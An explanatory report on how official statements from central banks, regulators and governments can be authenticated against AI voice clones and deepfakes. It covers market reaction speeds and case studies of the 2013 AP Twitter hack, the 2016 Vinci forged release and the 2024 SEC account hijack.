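# Authenticating Official Statements Against AI Impersonation: Central Banks, Governments and Markets

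## What does it mean to authenticate an official statement?

Authenticating an official statement means confirming who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose a bond trader sees a fifteen-second clip on social media in which a central bank governor seems to announce a cut in interest rates. She has a few seconds to decide whether to trade on it, and she loses money if she acts on a fake or waits when the clip is genuine.

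Investors trade on what central bankers say because central banks set the short-term interest rates from which lenders price much other borrowing. They also trade on the words of finance ministers and market regulators. Software can now imitate all of these people in deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video showing a real person saying or doing something they did not. Researchers disagree about how much damage deepfakes could do to a financial system. Marchetti (2022), in *Rolling in the deep(fakes)*, a Bank of Italy paper, warned that deepfakes spread on social media could create distrust of financial institutions and eventually have systemic effects. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, saw no serious threat to stability in mature, healthy economies, but a larger one in emerging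 markets and in countries already in a financial crisis. Both papers predate the current generation of voice tools.

### Authenticity and truth

People who ask whether a statement is "real" often confuse three questions: who issued it, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is true. Authentication covers only the first two.

Computer security distinguishes authenticity from integrity. NIST, the US standards agency, defines authenticity as the property that data came from its purported source, and integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction. A digital signature is a code that an issuer computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Under NIST's definition, a digital signature establishes origin and integrity and stops the signer from later denying having signed, but it does not establish that the file's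 contents are true.

*Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), a guide the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote with its British counterpart, compares authentication to a notary's work. A notary confirms who is signing and that they are signing willingly, and records the date, but does not confirm that the document is true. C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the Content Credentials standard for attaching signed information about origin and editing to media files, likewise says its checks do not judge whether that information is true. They cover only whether the record is intact and whether its signer is on a list of trusted signers.

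Some official statements become true by being issued, which complicates the distinction between authenticity and truth. When a rate-setting committee announces that it has cut its rate by a quarter point, the announcement is more or less the decision itself, and a trader who has confirmed that the committee issued it has little left to check. When the same committee forecasts inflation, or a regulator declares that a troubled bank is sound, authentication establishes only that the authority made the statement.

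"Who issued it" can also refer to either a person or an office. *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues. The Federal Open Market Committee decides interest rates, so confirming Barr's identity would not make his speech a rate decision, and the trader in the opening example could hear from a genuine governor without there being a rate cut.

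### How false statements arise

A false official statement can result from forgery, account takeover, misquotation, or an official's own mistake. Authentication protects strongly against forgery, partially against takeover and misquotation, and not at all against mistakes.

A forger fabricates a document, voice or video and attributes it to an authority. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes fraudsters who used a fake Singaporean prime minister on a Zoom call to steal US$3.8 million. Authentication should expose forgers because they do not hold the authority's signing key and cannot post on its website. But a missing signature is a warning only if everybody knows that the authority signs everything, because otherwise an unsigned statement could still be genuine.

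Bateman describes a fake "leaked" recording of officials worrying privately about inflation and planning to raise rates. Even a central bank that strictly signed its official statements could not disprove the recording by pointing to a missing signature, because no central bank would sign a private conversation. It would have to prove that the conversation never took place, relying mostly on its reputation.

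In an account takeover, an intruder publishes through the authority's genuine account, for example by falsely announcing a rate cut on the central bank's social media page. Hackers posted a false report this way from the account of a news agency, the Associated Press, in 2013. Checking the source makes the false statement more convincing, because the account is genuine. Authentication helps only if it relies on something the intruder has not also stolen, such as a signing key that the bank keeps on a separate machine.

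An official statement can be misquoted without any attacker being involved. For example, a governor might say that the committee discussed a rate cut, a headline writer might shorten this to "cut", and a hundred accounts might repeat the headline. Authentication cannot prevent bad paraphrases, but it can give readers a trustworthy original to compare them with, if they reach it in time.

Bateman lists ways to deliberately mislead people with real footage, such as mislabeling a clip, taking it out of context, or splicing it into a new order. A digital signature would reveal the splicing, because the altered file would no longer match the signature. It would not by itself reveal that someone had reposted an unaltered clip of last year's rate cut as today's. The speaker is genuine and the file is intact, so only a trustworthy date would expose the deception. This is one reason the C2PA standard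 allows for time stamps from an independent authority.

Authenticating an institution's statements does not cover fakes that imitate someone else. Lenta.ru's *В соцсетях распространили дипфейк об отставке главы ЦБ Набиуллиной* (October 2026) describes an AI-made video in which an economist, Pavel Lisovsky, appeared to discuss the consequences of the Russian central bank governor's resignation. The video imitated a commentator and contained no statement from the bank, so a check on the bank's statements would not have applied to it.

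An authentic statement can still contain a mistake. A press office may upload the wrong draft of a decision, or a minister may misread a figure on live television. These statements pass every check because the authority issued them and nobody altered them, and a signature only makes people more confident in the error.

### The forms in which a central bank speaks

How easily a trader can place a statement depends a good deal on its type. The Fed is a convenient example because it publishes its timetable. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*, the Federal Open Market Committee holds eight regular meetings a year and others as needed. The times below come from the Fed's *December 2026* and July calendars.

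| Form | Scheduled? | Example from the Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision statement | Yes, except after an emergency meeting | 2:00 p.m., 9 December 2026 |
| Press conference | Yes | 2:30 p.m. the same day |
| Minutes | Yes | 2:00 p.m., 30 December, three weeks after the decision |
| Speeches, panels and testimony to legislators | Time yes, content no | Chair's testimony to Congress, 10:00 a.m. on 14 and 15 July 2026 |
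| Interviews | Usually not | |
| Social media posts | No | |

Checking a statement against the official timetable is free but crude. A rate decision that appears on a morning with no meeting is suspicious, and so is an interview about the path of interest rates in the days before a meeting, when Fed policy limits what officials may say in public. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists the current blackout period as 28 November to 10 December 2026. But a forger could also use the timetable, releasing a false decision statement a minute before 2:00 p.m. on 9 December, when everyone would be expecting one. The committee can also meet at other times when it needs to, so an unscheduled announcement could be real.

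The mix of forms has also been shifting. The Fed put out no statement after its meetings until February 1994, and for decades afterwards it explained itself more and more. But Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, has sharply cut the post-meeting statement and removed its guidance about the next moves in rates, according to *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026). *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (Raw Story, 2026), citing the *New York Times*, adds that he is reducing how often the committee votes on rates. *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* (Campbell, 2026) found that officials other than the chair have been speaking more and more often over the past few decades.

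This probably makes forgery a little easier. When a chair signals each move weeks ahead, a fake surprise cut contradicts the chair's earlier statements, and a trader can dismiss it for that reason alone. With less guidance, traders have less to check a fake against. And when more market-moving remarks come from a dozen officials at conferences, a smaller share of them come at the scheduled times that everyone watches.

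### What a voice clone is

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) discusses voice cloning alongside two related techniques. Text-to-speech reads typed text aloud in a voice that need not be a particular person's. Voice conversion changes the voice in one person's speech while keeping the words. Cloning starts from typed text and a sample of the target person's speech.

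Developers train a model once, on a huge quantity of speech by many people, and it learns how sounds run together and how pitch rises and falls. The Qwen Team used more than five million hours of speech (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). To copy a particular voice, a user supplies a short recording, which a second program reduces to a compact numerical description. The model then uses that description to read out, in that voice, whatever the user types. The training data does not need to include the target's voice. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a model in November that describes each voice with a list of 192 numbers (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). Barr points out that the copy reproduces phrasing, tone and inflection as well as words.

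The Qwen Team's model clones a voice from three seconds of speech and starts producing audio about a tenth of a second after it receives the text. ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a laptop or a smartphone. Anyone can download either model. In 2020, Bateman reported that a leading vendor needed five minutes of speech for a convincing clone and one minute for a passable one, and that three seconds gave only very crude results. A half-hour press conference contains six hundred three-second samples, so a lack of recordings will not stop anyone from cloning a central bank governor's voice.

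Listeners often mistake a cloned voice for the real one, and they also reject many genuine recordings. For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings of 100 celebrities, about twelve seconds long on average, to 1,290 people and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "same" for 59% of pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same person, compared with 69% for two genuine recordings of the same person and 26% for recordings of two different people. They therefore rejected nearly a third of the genuine pairs. In most trials the listeners did not recognise the celebrity, and people do better with voices they know. A trader who has followed a central bank chair for years may therefore be harder to fool, or she may be more likely to accept a good clone as the chair, and the experiment does not settle which.

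Other studies have also found that people struggle to recognise AI-generated voices. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people mistook a voice clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time, and were right only about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), listeners judging scam calls did worse, scoring 37.5%. That study is weak evidence about impersonation because it had only 22 participants and used generic synthetic voices instead of clones. Most listeners also mistook five of the eight genuine human recordings for AI. A central bank making an urgent announcement has reason to worry about that error as well.

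Software may detect synthetic speech better than human listeners can, but that does not establish whether a statement is authentic. A central bank could issue an AI-dubbed translation of its governor's remarks, which would be both synthetic and authentic, and a gifted mimic could forge a statement without AI.

On a private call, the listener can test the speaker's identity by asking a question. Barr recounts how a Ferrari executive exposed a deepfake of the chief executive with a personal question that only the real man could have answered. A trader watching a clip can't question the speaker, so she has to verify the statement by something other than how the speaker looks and sounds.

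### Three safeguards

An authority can name one official channel, usually its own website, where its decisions always appear first, so that a "decision" missing from it is suspect. It can also digitally sign each statement, so that anyone with a copy can check who issued it and whether the wording has been changed. Newsrooms, traders or exchanges can adopt a holding period, a deliberate wait before they publish a statement or trade on it, to allow time to confirm it.

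Of these, only the wait offers any protection against an official's own mistake, since it gives the authority a chance to issue a correction. It is also the one traders have most reason to resist. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that, for short-lived events, checking where something came from may take longer than the event allows, and a market that moves in seconds leaves very little time.

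## How quickly do markets act on a central banker's words and voice?

How long a trader has to check a statement depends on how quickly others trade on it. Economists have measured that speed best for the Fed, because it announces in advance the minute its decisions will come out. They compare prices just before the release with prices shortly after.

### The event window

Prices move when an announcement differs from what traders expected. If everyone is certain that the Fed will cut its interest rate by a quarter point, prices already reflect the cut and the announcement doesn't move them. To measure how much news an announcement contained, researchers can use interest-rate futures, which record what traders expected beforehand. A federal funds future is a contract that pays out according to the average overnight bank lending rate, which the Fed steers, over one calendar month. Traders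 quote its price as 100 minus the rate they expect. *Real-time Price Discovery via Verbal Communication* (Gómez-Cram and Grotteria, 2021) gives the example of a price of 94.25, which implies a rate of 5.75%.

The event window is the short period around the announcement over which researchers measure the price change. It usually opens ten minutes before the announcement and closes twenty minutes after. The surprise is the change in the implied rate across the window:

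surprise = (100 − price after) − (100 − price before) = price before − price after

When the Fed cut its rate on 31 July 2019, the announcement acted on markets like a small increase because traders had, on average, expected a larger cut. According to Gómez-Cram and Grotteria, traders expected a quarter-point cut with some chance of a half-point cut, an average of 35 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the Fed cut by 25. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the rate is 4.00% and a future covers a month that begins just after the meeting. Traders give a quarter-point cut a 60% chance and a half-point cut a 40% chance, so the average expected cut is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 35 basis points. At 1:50 p.m. the implied rate is 3.65% and the future trades at 96.35. At 2:00 the Fed announces a quarter-point cut, which will take the rate to 3.75%, and by 2:20 the future has fallen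 to 96.25. The surprise is 96.35 − 96.25 = 0.10, or ten basis points upwards.

If the meeting fell halfway through the contract month, the old rate would set half of the average, and the same surprise would move the price by only five basis points. Researchers correct for this by scaling up the price change.

A fake statement that announces what everyone expects does not move prices, so a forger who wants a large move has to announce something surprising. But a surprising statement is also the kind a careful trader is most likely to check.

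Researchers keep the window narrow to exclude other news. In the early 1990s the Fed sometimes changed its rate straight after the monthly employment report, so anyone comparing prices over the whole day would have credited the Fed with moves that the jobs figures caused. Jensen (2025), in *Flexible Windows and Loadings for Identifying Monetary Policy Surprises*, explains that the half-hour window came into use to deal with this problem.

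A narrow window misses slow reactions. Jensen, in a preliminary draft, used records of every trade in Eurodollar futures from 1988 to 2022. These were contracts on the rate at which banks lent each other dollars for three months, and traders used them to bet on Fed policy a year or more ahead. Prices took 45 minutes on average to settle after an announcement, and the half-hour window caught about 80% of the move. Trading volume stayed above normal for up to 90 minutes. When he extended each window until volume returned to normal, and gave more weight to the contracts that traded most, the estimated effect of a typical surprise on ten-year government borrowing costs rose from 0.9 to 3.4 basis points. The future for the current month did not show this delay, because the announced rate fixes nearly all of its value. Traders seem to absorb the announced rate at once, then take most of an hour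 to work out what the words imply about later meetings. A longer window lets in more unrelated news, though, so some of the extra movement may have nothing to do with the Fed.

### Milliseconds for figures, about a second for a statement

Price changes over a half-hour window show how large a reaction was, but not how quickly it began. To measure speed, researchers need prices timestamped to the millisecond, and they have mostly studied reactions to scheduled economic figures, such as the monthly count of jobs. A program needs very little judgement to trade on such a figure. It receives the number in machine-readable form, compares it with the average forecast, and buys or sells.

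*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (Chordia, Green and Kottimukkalur, 2016) covers a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, from 2008 to 2014, and futures on the same index from mid-2011. Of 27 kinds of economic release, it analyses the 18 that clearly moved share prices. Prices responded within a tenth of a second, and the response was complete within five seconds. People need about a fifth of a second to react to a single expected signal, so the first traders must have been programs. The published version, *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2018), reports a first response at five milliseconds, with trading more than a hundred times as intense as before the release.

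The 2016 version examines the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment, which Reuters used to sell to some clients two seconds before everyone else got it. The fund's price made about 73% of its ten-second move within half a second of the early release, so most of the move was over before the public had the figure.

Markets react to company results at similar speeds. According to *Warp speed price moves* (2026), trading starts 15 milliseconds after an earnings announcement, and more than 800 trades follow in the first second. The documentation of a research project called *Automated Trading System*, which covers US economic news from 2019 to 2025, reports that most trading profits came in the first 200 microseconds on the Chicago futures exchange and the first 30 milliseconds on Eurex, its German counterpart. On the Chicago exchange, trades after those 200 microseconds lost money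 on average. These figures deserve some caution, because the documentation also reports reactions on Eurex after four nanoseconds. Light travels little more than a metre in that time, so those orders must already have been on their way when the news came out.

Trading first on a release earns less than the speed of the market's reaction suggests. Chordia and colleagues estimated that all the traders who bet in the right direction made a combined profit of about $19,000 per release on the index fund and about $50,000 on the futures. In the 2016 version of their paper, the profit on the fund fell from $38,000 per release in 2011 to nothing in 2014, as more fast traders competed for it. A firm that doesn't compete on speed gives up little of this profit by pausing to check where a figure came from, though the price will have moved by the time it finishes.

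A program has to interpret the text of a policy statement. The Fed makes this easier by reusing most of its wording from one meeting to the next. Gómez-Cram and Grotteria found that each statement between 2011 and 2020 differed from the previous one in about four sentences, and that the average change was seven words long. A program can compare the two texts and focus on the changes, as newspapers also do within a couple of minutes.

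The best recent measurements of how quickly markets react to statements come from Dutta (2026), in *Exact Phase-Type Point Processes for Certified Measurement and Prediction of Event Streams*. He followed six markets (two currency pairs, gold, US shares, bitcoin and ether) around 670 scheduled releases, including Fed statements, between January 2022 and August 2026. He recorded an event each time a price moved by a small fixed step, then fitted a model that separates moves caused directly by news from those triggered by earlier moves. To account for ordinary daily patterns, he ran the same analysis on matching days without a release. Fed statements produced about four times as much direct activity as the matching days.

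The direct reaction was over almost at once, with half of it arriving within 1.1 seconds for the releases that passed his test. The total reaction took far longer. After a Fed statement, half of the extra activity arrived within 36 to 89 seconds, depending on the market, and ninety percent within about nine or ten minutes. Most of this activity was a response to earlier price moves, which Dutta estimates lead to roughly seven in every eight moves. In a simplified version with a single market, one move caused by news leads on average to 0.87 further moves, and each of those to 0.87 more, so the total, counting the first, is 1 / (1 − 0.87), or nearly eight.

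If a false statement set off the same kind of chain reaction, most of the trading that followed would come from people and programs responding to the price, many of whom would never have seen the statement. Checking the source could stop the first traders, but it could do little about the rest, because the price they are responding to is genuine.

Markets may also be acting faster on longer documents, such as the minutes of Fed meetings, which run to many pages. According to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), the direction US shares move in the first 15 seconds after the minutes are released has, since 2017, more often matched their direction after 15 minutes. Before then the two seemed unrelated. The IMF connects this with large language models, which it dates to 2017. The timing is weak evidence of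 the cause, since trading programs of every kind were improving in those years. But no person reads the minutes in 15 seconds, so some software must be getting the gist right. Most of the firms that the IMF consulted in 2024 regarded a "human in the loop" as essential to any AI-based strategy, although a person who approves a strategy need not approve each trade.

### Words spoken over an hour

The Fed chair's press conferences start half an hour after the statement. Gómez-Cram and Grotteria studied all 41 held between April 2011 and January 2020. On average, the chair read a prepared opening for ten minutes and then answered about 23 questions over the next 45 minutes. They split the audio into pieces of about three seconds, transcribed them with speech-recognition software, corrected the text against the official transcripts, and matched each minute's words with that minute's prices.

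By their figures, the press conference moves share prices, up or down, by about as much on average as the decision does, and it moves interest rates several years ahead by nearly as much.

| Average move, in basis points | Around the statement | During the press conference |
|---|---|---|
| Federal funds futures, 1 to 6 months ahead | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Eurodollar futures, 6 to 12 months ahead | 2.7 | 1.4 |
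| Eurodollar futures, 24 to 70 months ahead | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Shares | 36 | 37 |
| Exchange rates | 31 | 24 |

They also found that prices tended to move in the same direction during the press conference as they had around the statement. The correlation between the two moves was 58% for five-year Eurodollar futures and 44% for the S&P 500. Days without a press conference showed no such pattern. The continuation came from the question session, particularly the minutes when the chair explained what had changed in the statement. On 31 July 2019, for example, reporters pressed Jerome Powell on a new sentence about the future path of rates, and at 2:37 p.m. he called the rate cut a "mid-cycle adjustment to policy". Traders, who had had the written statement for 37 minutes, took this to mean that no series of cuts was coming.

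*The Fed's Fine-Tune* (Byun, Fees and colleagues, 2026), a Fed staff paper, compares market reactions to 259 statements, 85 press conferences and 707 speeches by the chair from 1995 to April 2025. Under Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, the press conference tended to push prices further in the direction the statement had moved them. Under Jerome Powell, from 2018, the two reactions had no reliable relationship and often went in opposite directions. On 15 June 2022, for example, the Fed raised its rate by three-quarters of a point. The rate that futures implied for a year ahead first rose, then fell back while Powell talked.

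Byun and colleagues attribute the reversals to the different amounts of detail in statements and press conferences. They trained a language model to label each paragraph as hawkish (leaning towards higher rates), dovish (towards lower ones) or neutral. More than three-quarters of statements were entirely hawkish or entirely dovish, compared with only a quarter of press conferences. A chair can defend a large increase and still make a few dovish remarks, and those remarks were informative. The balance of a press conference correlated at 0.87 with the Fed's rate nine meetings later, against a peak of 0.79 for statements. The 0.87 figure comes from one country's data over a few interest-rate cycles, and it is inflated because both series move slowly. Still, a trader who confirmed that the June 2022 statement was genuine but ignored the press conference that followed would have misjudged where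 rates were expected to go.

The two studies give more information about the size of the market reaction than about its speed. Gómez-Cram and Grotteria matched words to prices by the minute, so their data would not distinguish a program that traded on a phrase within two seconds from a person who took fifty. Dutta found no direct reaction to press conferences beyond what he saw on matching days, probably because his model measures time from the scheduled start, while news comes at unpredictable points over the following hour. The reaction to speech appears to take minutes, but none of these researchers has ruled out that its first part now takes seconds.

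### Speeches between meetings

Speeches move markets less on average. In the staff paper by Byun and colleagues, 76% of the chair's speeches moved futures by less than three basis points. The sample includes every speech, even those that don't discuss interest rates, so a low average is to be expected, and the paper notes that a few speeches moved markets as much as a press conference does. *Mind Your Language*, by Ahrens, Erdemlioglu and colleagues, examines speeches by Fed officials in general. It measures how much a speech changes the forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment that a listener would make, and whether that change affects market volatility. It found effects on the volatility of both shares and bonds, and on the risk of extreme moves. Chairs' speeches changed forecasts more than their colleagues' speeches did and raised volatility, although the economic content of a chair's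 speech could also calm markets.

The two results are compatible because a speech can make prices more volatile without moving them much on average. Both come from genuine speeches, which chairs word carefully to avoid startling anyone. A forger would want to startle markets, so the average reaction to genuine speeches probably understates the damage a fake could do.

### How long a check can take

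When trading programs read a scheduled figure or statement, a check has to finish within a few milliseconds to about a second to be useful. That is too short for a person to act, so the check has to run inside the trading program before the order goes out, and it has to work on the text itself.

Speech allows more time for checking. A reporter or trader who hears an astonishing remark in a clip may have a minute or more to see whether it also appears on the central bank's live feed. Prices keep adjusting for perhaps 45 minutes after a statement, so a confirmation that arrives after five minutes still reaches many people who have yet to trade.

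This evidence has a large gap because the reaction times come mostly from scheduled releases, when firms have programs waiting for a known document at a known time. Jensen's data include 32 unscheduled rate decisions, but his 45 minutes is an average and does not show how quickly traders reacted to those. Byun and colleagues include seven unscheduled statements among their 259, but measure the size of the reaction rather than its speed. An unexpected clip on social media has to be noticed before anyone can trade on it, which might take minutes, or almost no time if a program is already watching the account.

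### Tone of voice and facial expression

Traders listen to how a chair speaks as well as to what the chair says, and economists have tried to measure whether delivery affects prices. In *The Voice of Monetary Policy*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2023) examined 692 answers given by Bernanke, Yellen and Powell at 36 press conferences between April 2011 and June 2019.

The researchers first trained a model to recognise emotion in a voice, using two public collections of acted speech. In one, 24 actors spoke two sentences in a range of emotions, and in the other, two actresses did the same with 200 words. The model learned to classify each recording as happy, pleasantly surprised, neutral, sad or angry from 180 numbers describing its loudness and pitch. It was right for 84% of the acted recordings held back for testing.

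They then ran the model on each of the chairs' answers and gave every press conference a score:

tone = (positive answers − negative answers) / (positive answers + negative answers)

Happy and pleasantly surprised answers count as positive, and sad and angry ones as negative. A press conference with ten positive, five negative and four neutral answers scores (10 − 5) / 15, or 0.33, on a scale from −1 to +1.

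The last step was to test whether a higher score went with higher share prices after controlling for the day's surprises in the interest rate, in guidance about future rates and in bond purchases, and for how hawkish or dovish the words were. A tone one standard deviation more positive, a typical difference between press conferences, went with a rise of about 75 basis points (0.75%) in the S&P 500. Per full point on the scale, the rise was about 100 basis points after five days. The paper likens this large effect to that of a typical surprise in the Fed's guidance about future rates.

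On the day of the press conference, however, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it built up over the following days. In an answer-by-answer analysis of the press conference, a positive tone raised share prices by about one basis point. The delay in the response is strange if traders were reacting to the sound of the chair's voice, because everyone had heard it within the hour. Gorodnichenko and colleagues suggest that markets may take time to interpret tone, or that tone gives an early hint of what Fed officials say in the following days. If the second explanation is right, the later remarks caused much of the five-day rise.

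The abstract of the working paper by Gorodnichenko and colleagues reports that the bond market "appears to take few vocal cues" from the chairs, while the abstract of the published article reports that other financial variables do respond. In the article's results, the prices of ordinary government bonds showed no significant response to tone of voice. A more positive tone was associated with lower expected inflation, measured by the gap between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds, and with a stronger dollar against the euro, but not against the yen. The evidence that voice alone matters is therefore weak for an impersonation aimed at interest rates, where a fake central banker would seem most useful.

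The emotion scores may be unreliable. The model learned from actors, who exaggerate, and a central banker answering a question about unemployment does not sound like an actress told to be angry. One of the two collections contains only two speakers, so the model's test probably included voices it had already trained on, and its 84% score is likely too high. The article also shows that the network's inner layers are all linear, which makes it a much simpler classifier than "deep learning" suggests. Bernanke had five press conferences with only positive emotion and Powell had five with only negative, so the score may partly reflect whose voice it is. The effect on shares survived tests that compared each chair only with himself or herself, and tests that used other ways of scoring the text, including scores by human readers. The researchers accept that tone could still reflect some feature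 of the words that all of these methods miss. With only 36 press conferences, a few unusual days can also change the result substantially.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues describe a similar finding for facial expressions. Curti and Kazinnik (2021) tracked Fed chairs' faces through press conferences and found that negative expressions lowered share prices within the day. The agreement between two groups using different signals is some evidence for the effect, but both studied press conferences from the same period, so both rely on few chairs and few events.

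A transcript does not record tone, so comparing a clip with the official transcript would not reveal a change in tone. Someone could use voice-conversion software to make the chair sound alarmed in a genuine recording while keeping every word. To catch the change, a listener would need to compare the clip with a recording that the central bank had published or signed. On present evidence, the immediate gain from altering the tone would be around one basis point on shares. The larger effect takes days, by which time somebody would probably have noticed the change.

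The spoken words are a bigger risk. Most of the price movement in a press conference comes from unscripted answers, and there is no official text to check them against when the chair gives them. A signed decision statement doesn't protect someone watching a doctored feed of the press conference. This gap may be widening under Kevin Warsh, since a shorter statement leaves more for the chair to explain aloud. Of the studies here, only Dutta's covers any of his term, and only the first few months.

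## What happened when false or mistaken official statements reached markets?

Trading firms prepare for scheduled announcements but not for false ones. In six cases between 2013 and 2026, a false or mistaken statement circulated under the name of an institution or official that traders trusted. Hackers hijacked a news agency's account in one case, in 2013, and forgers imitated a French construction company in another, in 2016. Neither target was a public authority, but the same methods would work against a finance ministry. French investigators reconstructed the timeline of the 2016 forgery almost to the second.

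### A hijacked news account, April 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter (now X) account, which had 1.9 million followers, and falsely reported that two explosions had hit the White House and hurt President Barack Obama. *Too Fast for the Market* (O'Rourke, 2013) noted that the recent Boston Marathon bombing made the news easy to believe. The takeover came after a phishing attack on the agency's corporate network, in which deceptive messages are used to trick staff into giving up passwords, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account*.

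The most detailed timing comes from a blog post, *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, based on the blogger's own price charts. The false tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. in New York, and selling began about two minutes later. S&P 500 futures fell about 16 points in the next two to three minutes and had fully recovered six minutes after the tweet. MPR News reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. Oil prices and US government bond yields also fell, according to WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues*.

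Within minutes, the agency's communications staff announced that hackers had posted the tweet. The White House spokesman, Jay Carney, told reporters he had just been with the president, who was fine. None of these accounts gives the exact minute of the denial. The denial may have ended the selling, or traders may already have noticed that no other newsroom was reporting an explosion.

O'Rourke put the loss in the value of US shares at $136 billion and WatersTechnology put it at $121 billion. This paper loss lasted a few minutes, but people who sold near the bottom lost real money to those who bought from them.

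In the following days many commentators blamed trading programs that read the news, a possibility Gandel (2013) raised in *Tweet Retreat*. The two-minute gap is some evidence against this, because a program watching the account could have sold within seconds, but the gap is a rough measurement from one blogger's reading of a chart. The academic article *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* argues that the speed of the event and the secrecy around trading algorithms make it hard to establish what caused what.

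### A forged press release, November 2016

On 22 November 2016, forgers emailed newsrooms a press release in the name of the construction company Vinci. They claimed that an internal audit had found about €3.6 billion of improper accounting transfers, that Vinci would report a loss, and that it had fired its finance director.

The forgers sent the email from a domain resembling Vinci's. The email named the company's real executives and auditors and listed its real spokesman as the press contact, but with a mobile number the forgers had chosen. They also set up a fake Vinci website with a copy of the release.

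One recipient was Bloomberg, a news agency whose terminals traders use around the world. The sequence below comes from *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), in which the AMF, the French market regulator, ruled on Bloomberg's role, and from a timeline Vinci published the day after the forgery.

| Paris time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05 | Newsrooms receive the forged release |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes its first headline, and nine more by 16:07 |
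| 16:08 | A colleague warns the two journalists that Bloomberg received a fake Vinci release in 2014, and notices that the domain is wrong |
| 16:10 | Vinci's spokesman denies the release by telephone |
| 16:14:07 to 16:16:32 | Bloomberg deletes its headlines and publishes five corrections |
| 16:15 | The exchange suspends trading in Vinci's shares |
| 16:19 | Trading resumes and the price recovers most of its fall |
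| 16:27 | The forgers send a second release, containing a partial denial |
| 16:49 | Vinci posts a written denial on its website (17:02, according to the AMF) |
| 17:35 | The forgers send a third release, claiming responsibility |

Vinci's share price fell 18.28% in the eight minutes after Bloomberg's first headline. For about half of that time, Bloomberg had the spokesman's denial or was about to get it, but its corrections began only when the fall was nearly over. Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange, automatically halts trading in a large company's shares when the price moves by more than 10%. The AMF counted three halts in Vinci that day, two as the price fell and one as it rose. The halts interrupted the fall but did not stop it at 10%.

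The shares closed 3.78% down, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (*Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021*, 2021), so about four-fifths of the fall had reversed by then. Investors who had sold because of the headlines still lost a total of €6.5 million.

The second forged release was the cleverest part of the hoax. Writing as Vinci, the forgers denied that the finance director had lost his job and complained of a smear, but hinted that the attackers had used information leaked from the company's offices. Bloomberg published several more items after receiving this release. A journalist who has just been fooled by a fake announcement is looking for a denial, and may check it less carefully than another announcement.

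### Why the regulator fined Bloomberg

In December 2019 the AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million for spreading information it should have known was false. The first headline appeared about a minute after the email arrived, too soon for anyone to have read all 590 words. The two journalists told investigators that they had looked at the date and place and judged the rest by its general appearance.

Bloomberg argued that the journalists had broken its procedures by ignoring a tool that marked emails from unknown senders in red. The AMF was not persuaded. Bloomberg had registered the addresses of only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not one of them. Genuine releases from the other 32 companies therefore produced the same red warning, which a journalist could dismiss with one click. People learn to ignore a warning that appears on most genuine messages, and a partly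 adopted system for signing official statements could have the same problem.

Bloomberg also argued that European market abuse law lets regulators punish journalists only if they profited from false news or intended to mislead the market. The Paris appeal court rejected this in 2021 but cut the fine to €3 million, because the AMF had given Bloomberg no credit for reacting quickly once it had doubts. In February 2024 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, dismissed Bloomberg's final appeal (*Arrêt n° 85 FS-B+R*, 2024). Under that ruling, a journalist who follows the profession's rules is not liable for passing on a forgery in good faith, but one who skips the checks can be held liable.

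The judges accepted that checking Vinci's official website would have exposed the forgery, because the release was not there. That check would have worked only for someone who went to the site independently, since the links in the email led to an imitation site on the forgers' domain. The French financial police never identified the forgers.

### A hijacked regulator's account, January 2024

In early January 2024, investors were waiting for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. These funds let people invest in bitcoin by buying shares on a stock exchange.

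According to the SEC's own timeline (SEC, 2024), an intruder took control of the agency's X account shortly after 4:00 p.m. in Washington on 9 January. At 4:11 the intruder announced that the SEC had approved the funds, and about two minutes later added a second post that read only "$BTC", the symbol for bitcoin. At 4:26 SEC staff posted a warning from the account of the agency's chair, Gary Gensler. They corrected the false post on the hijacked account at 4:42, 31 minutes after it appeared.

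For some of the 16 minutes between the warning and the correction, readers may have seen two genuine SEC accounts contradicting each other, with nothing on X to show which one the intruder controlled. The SEC believes the intruder lost access between 4:40 and 5:30, so the intruder may still have had access to the account when the correction went out at 4:42.

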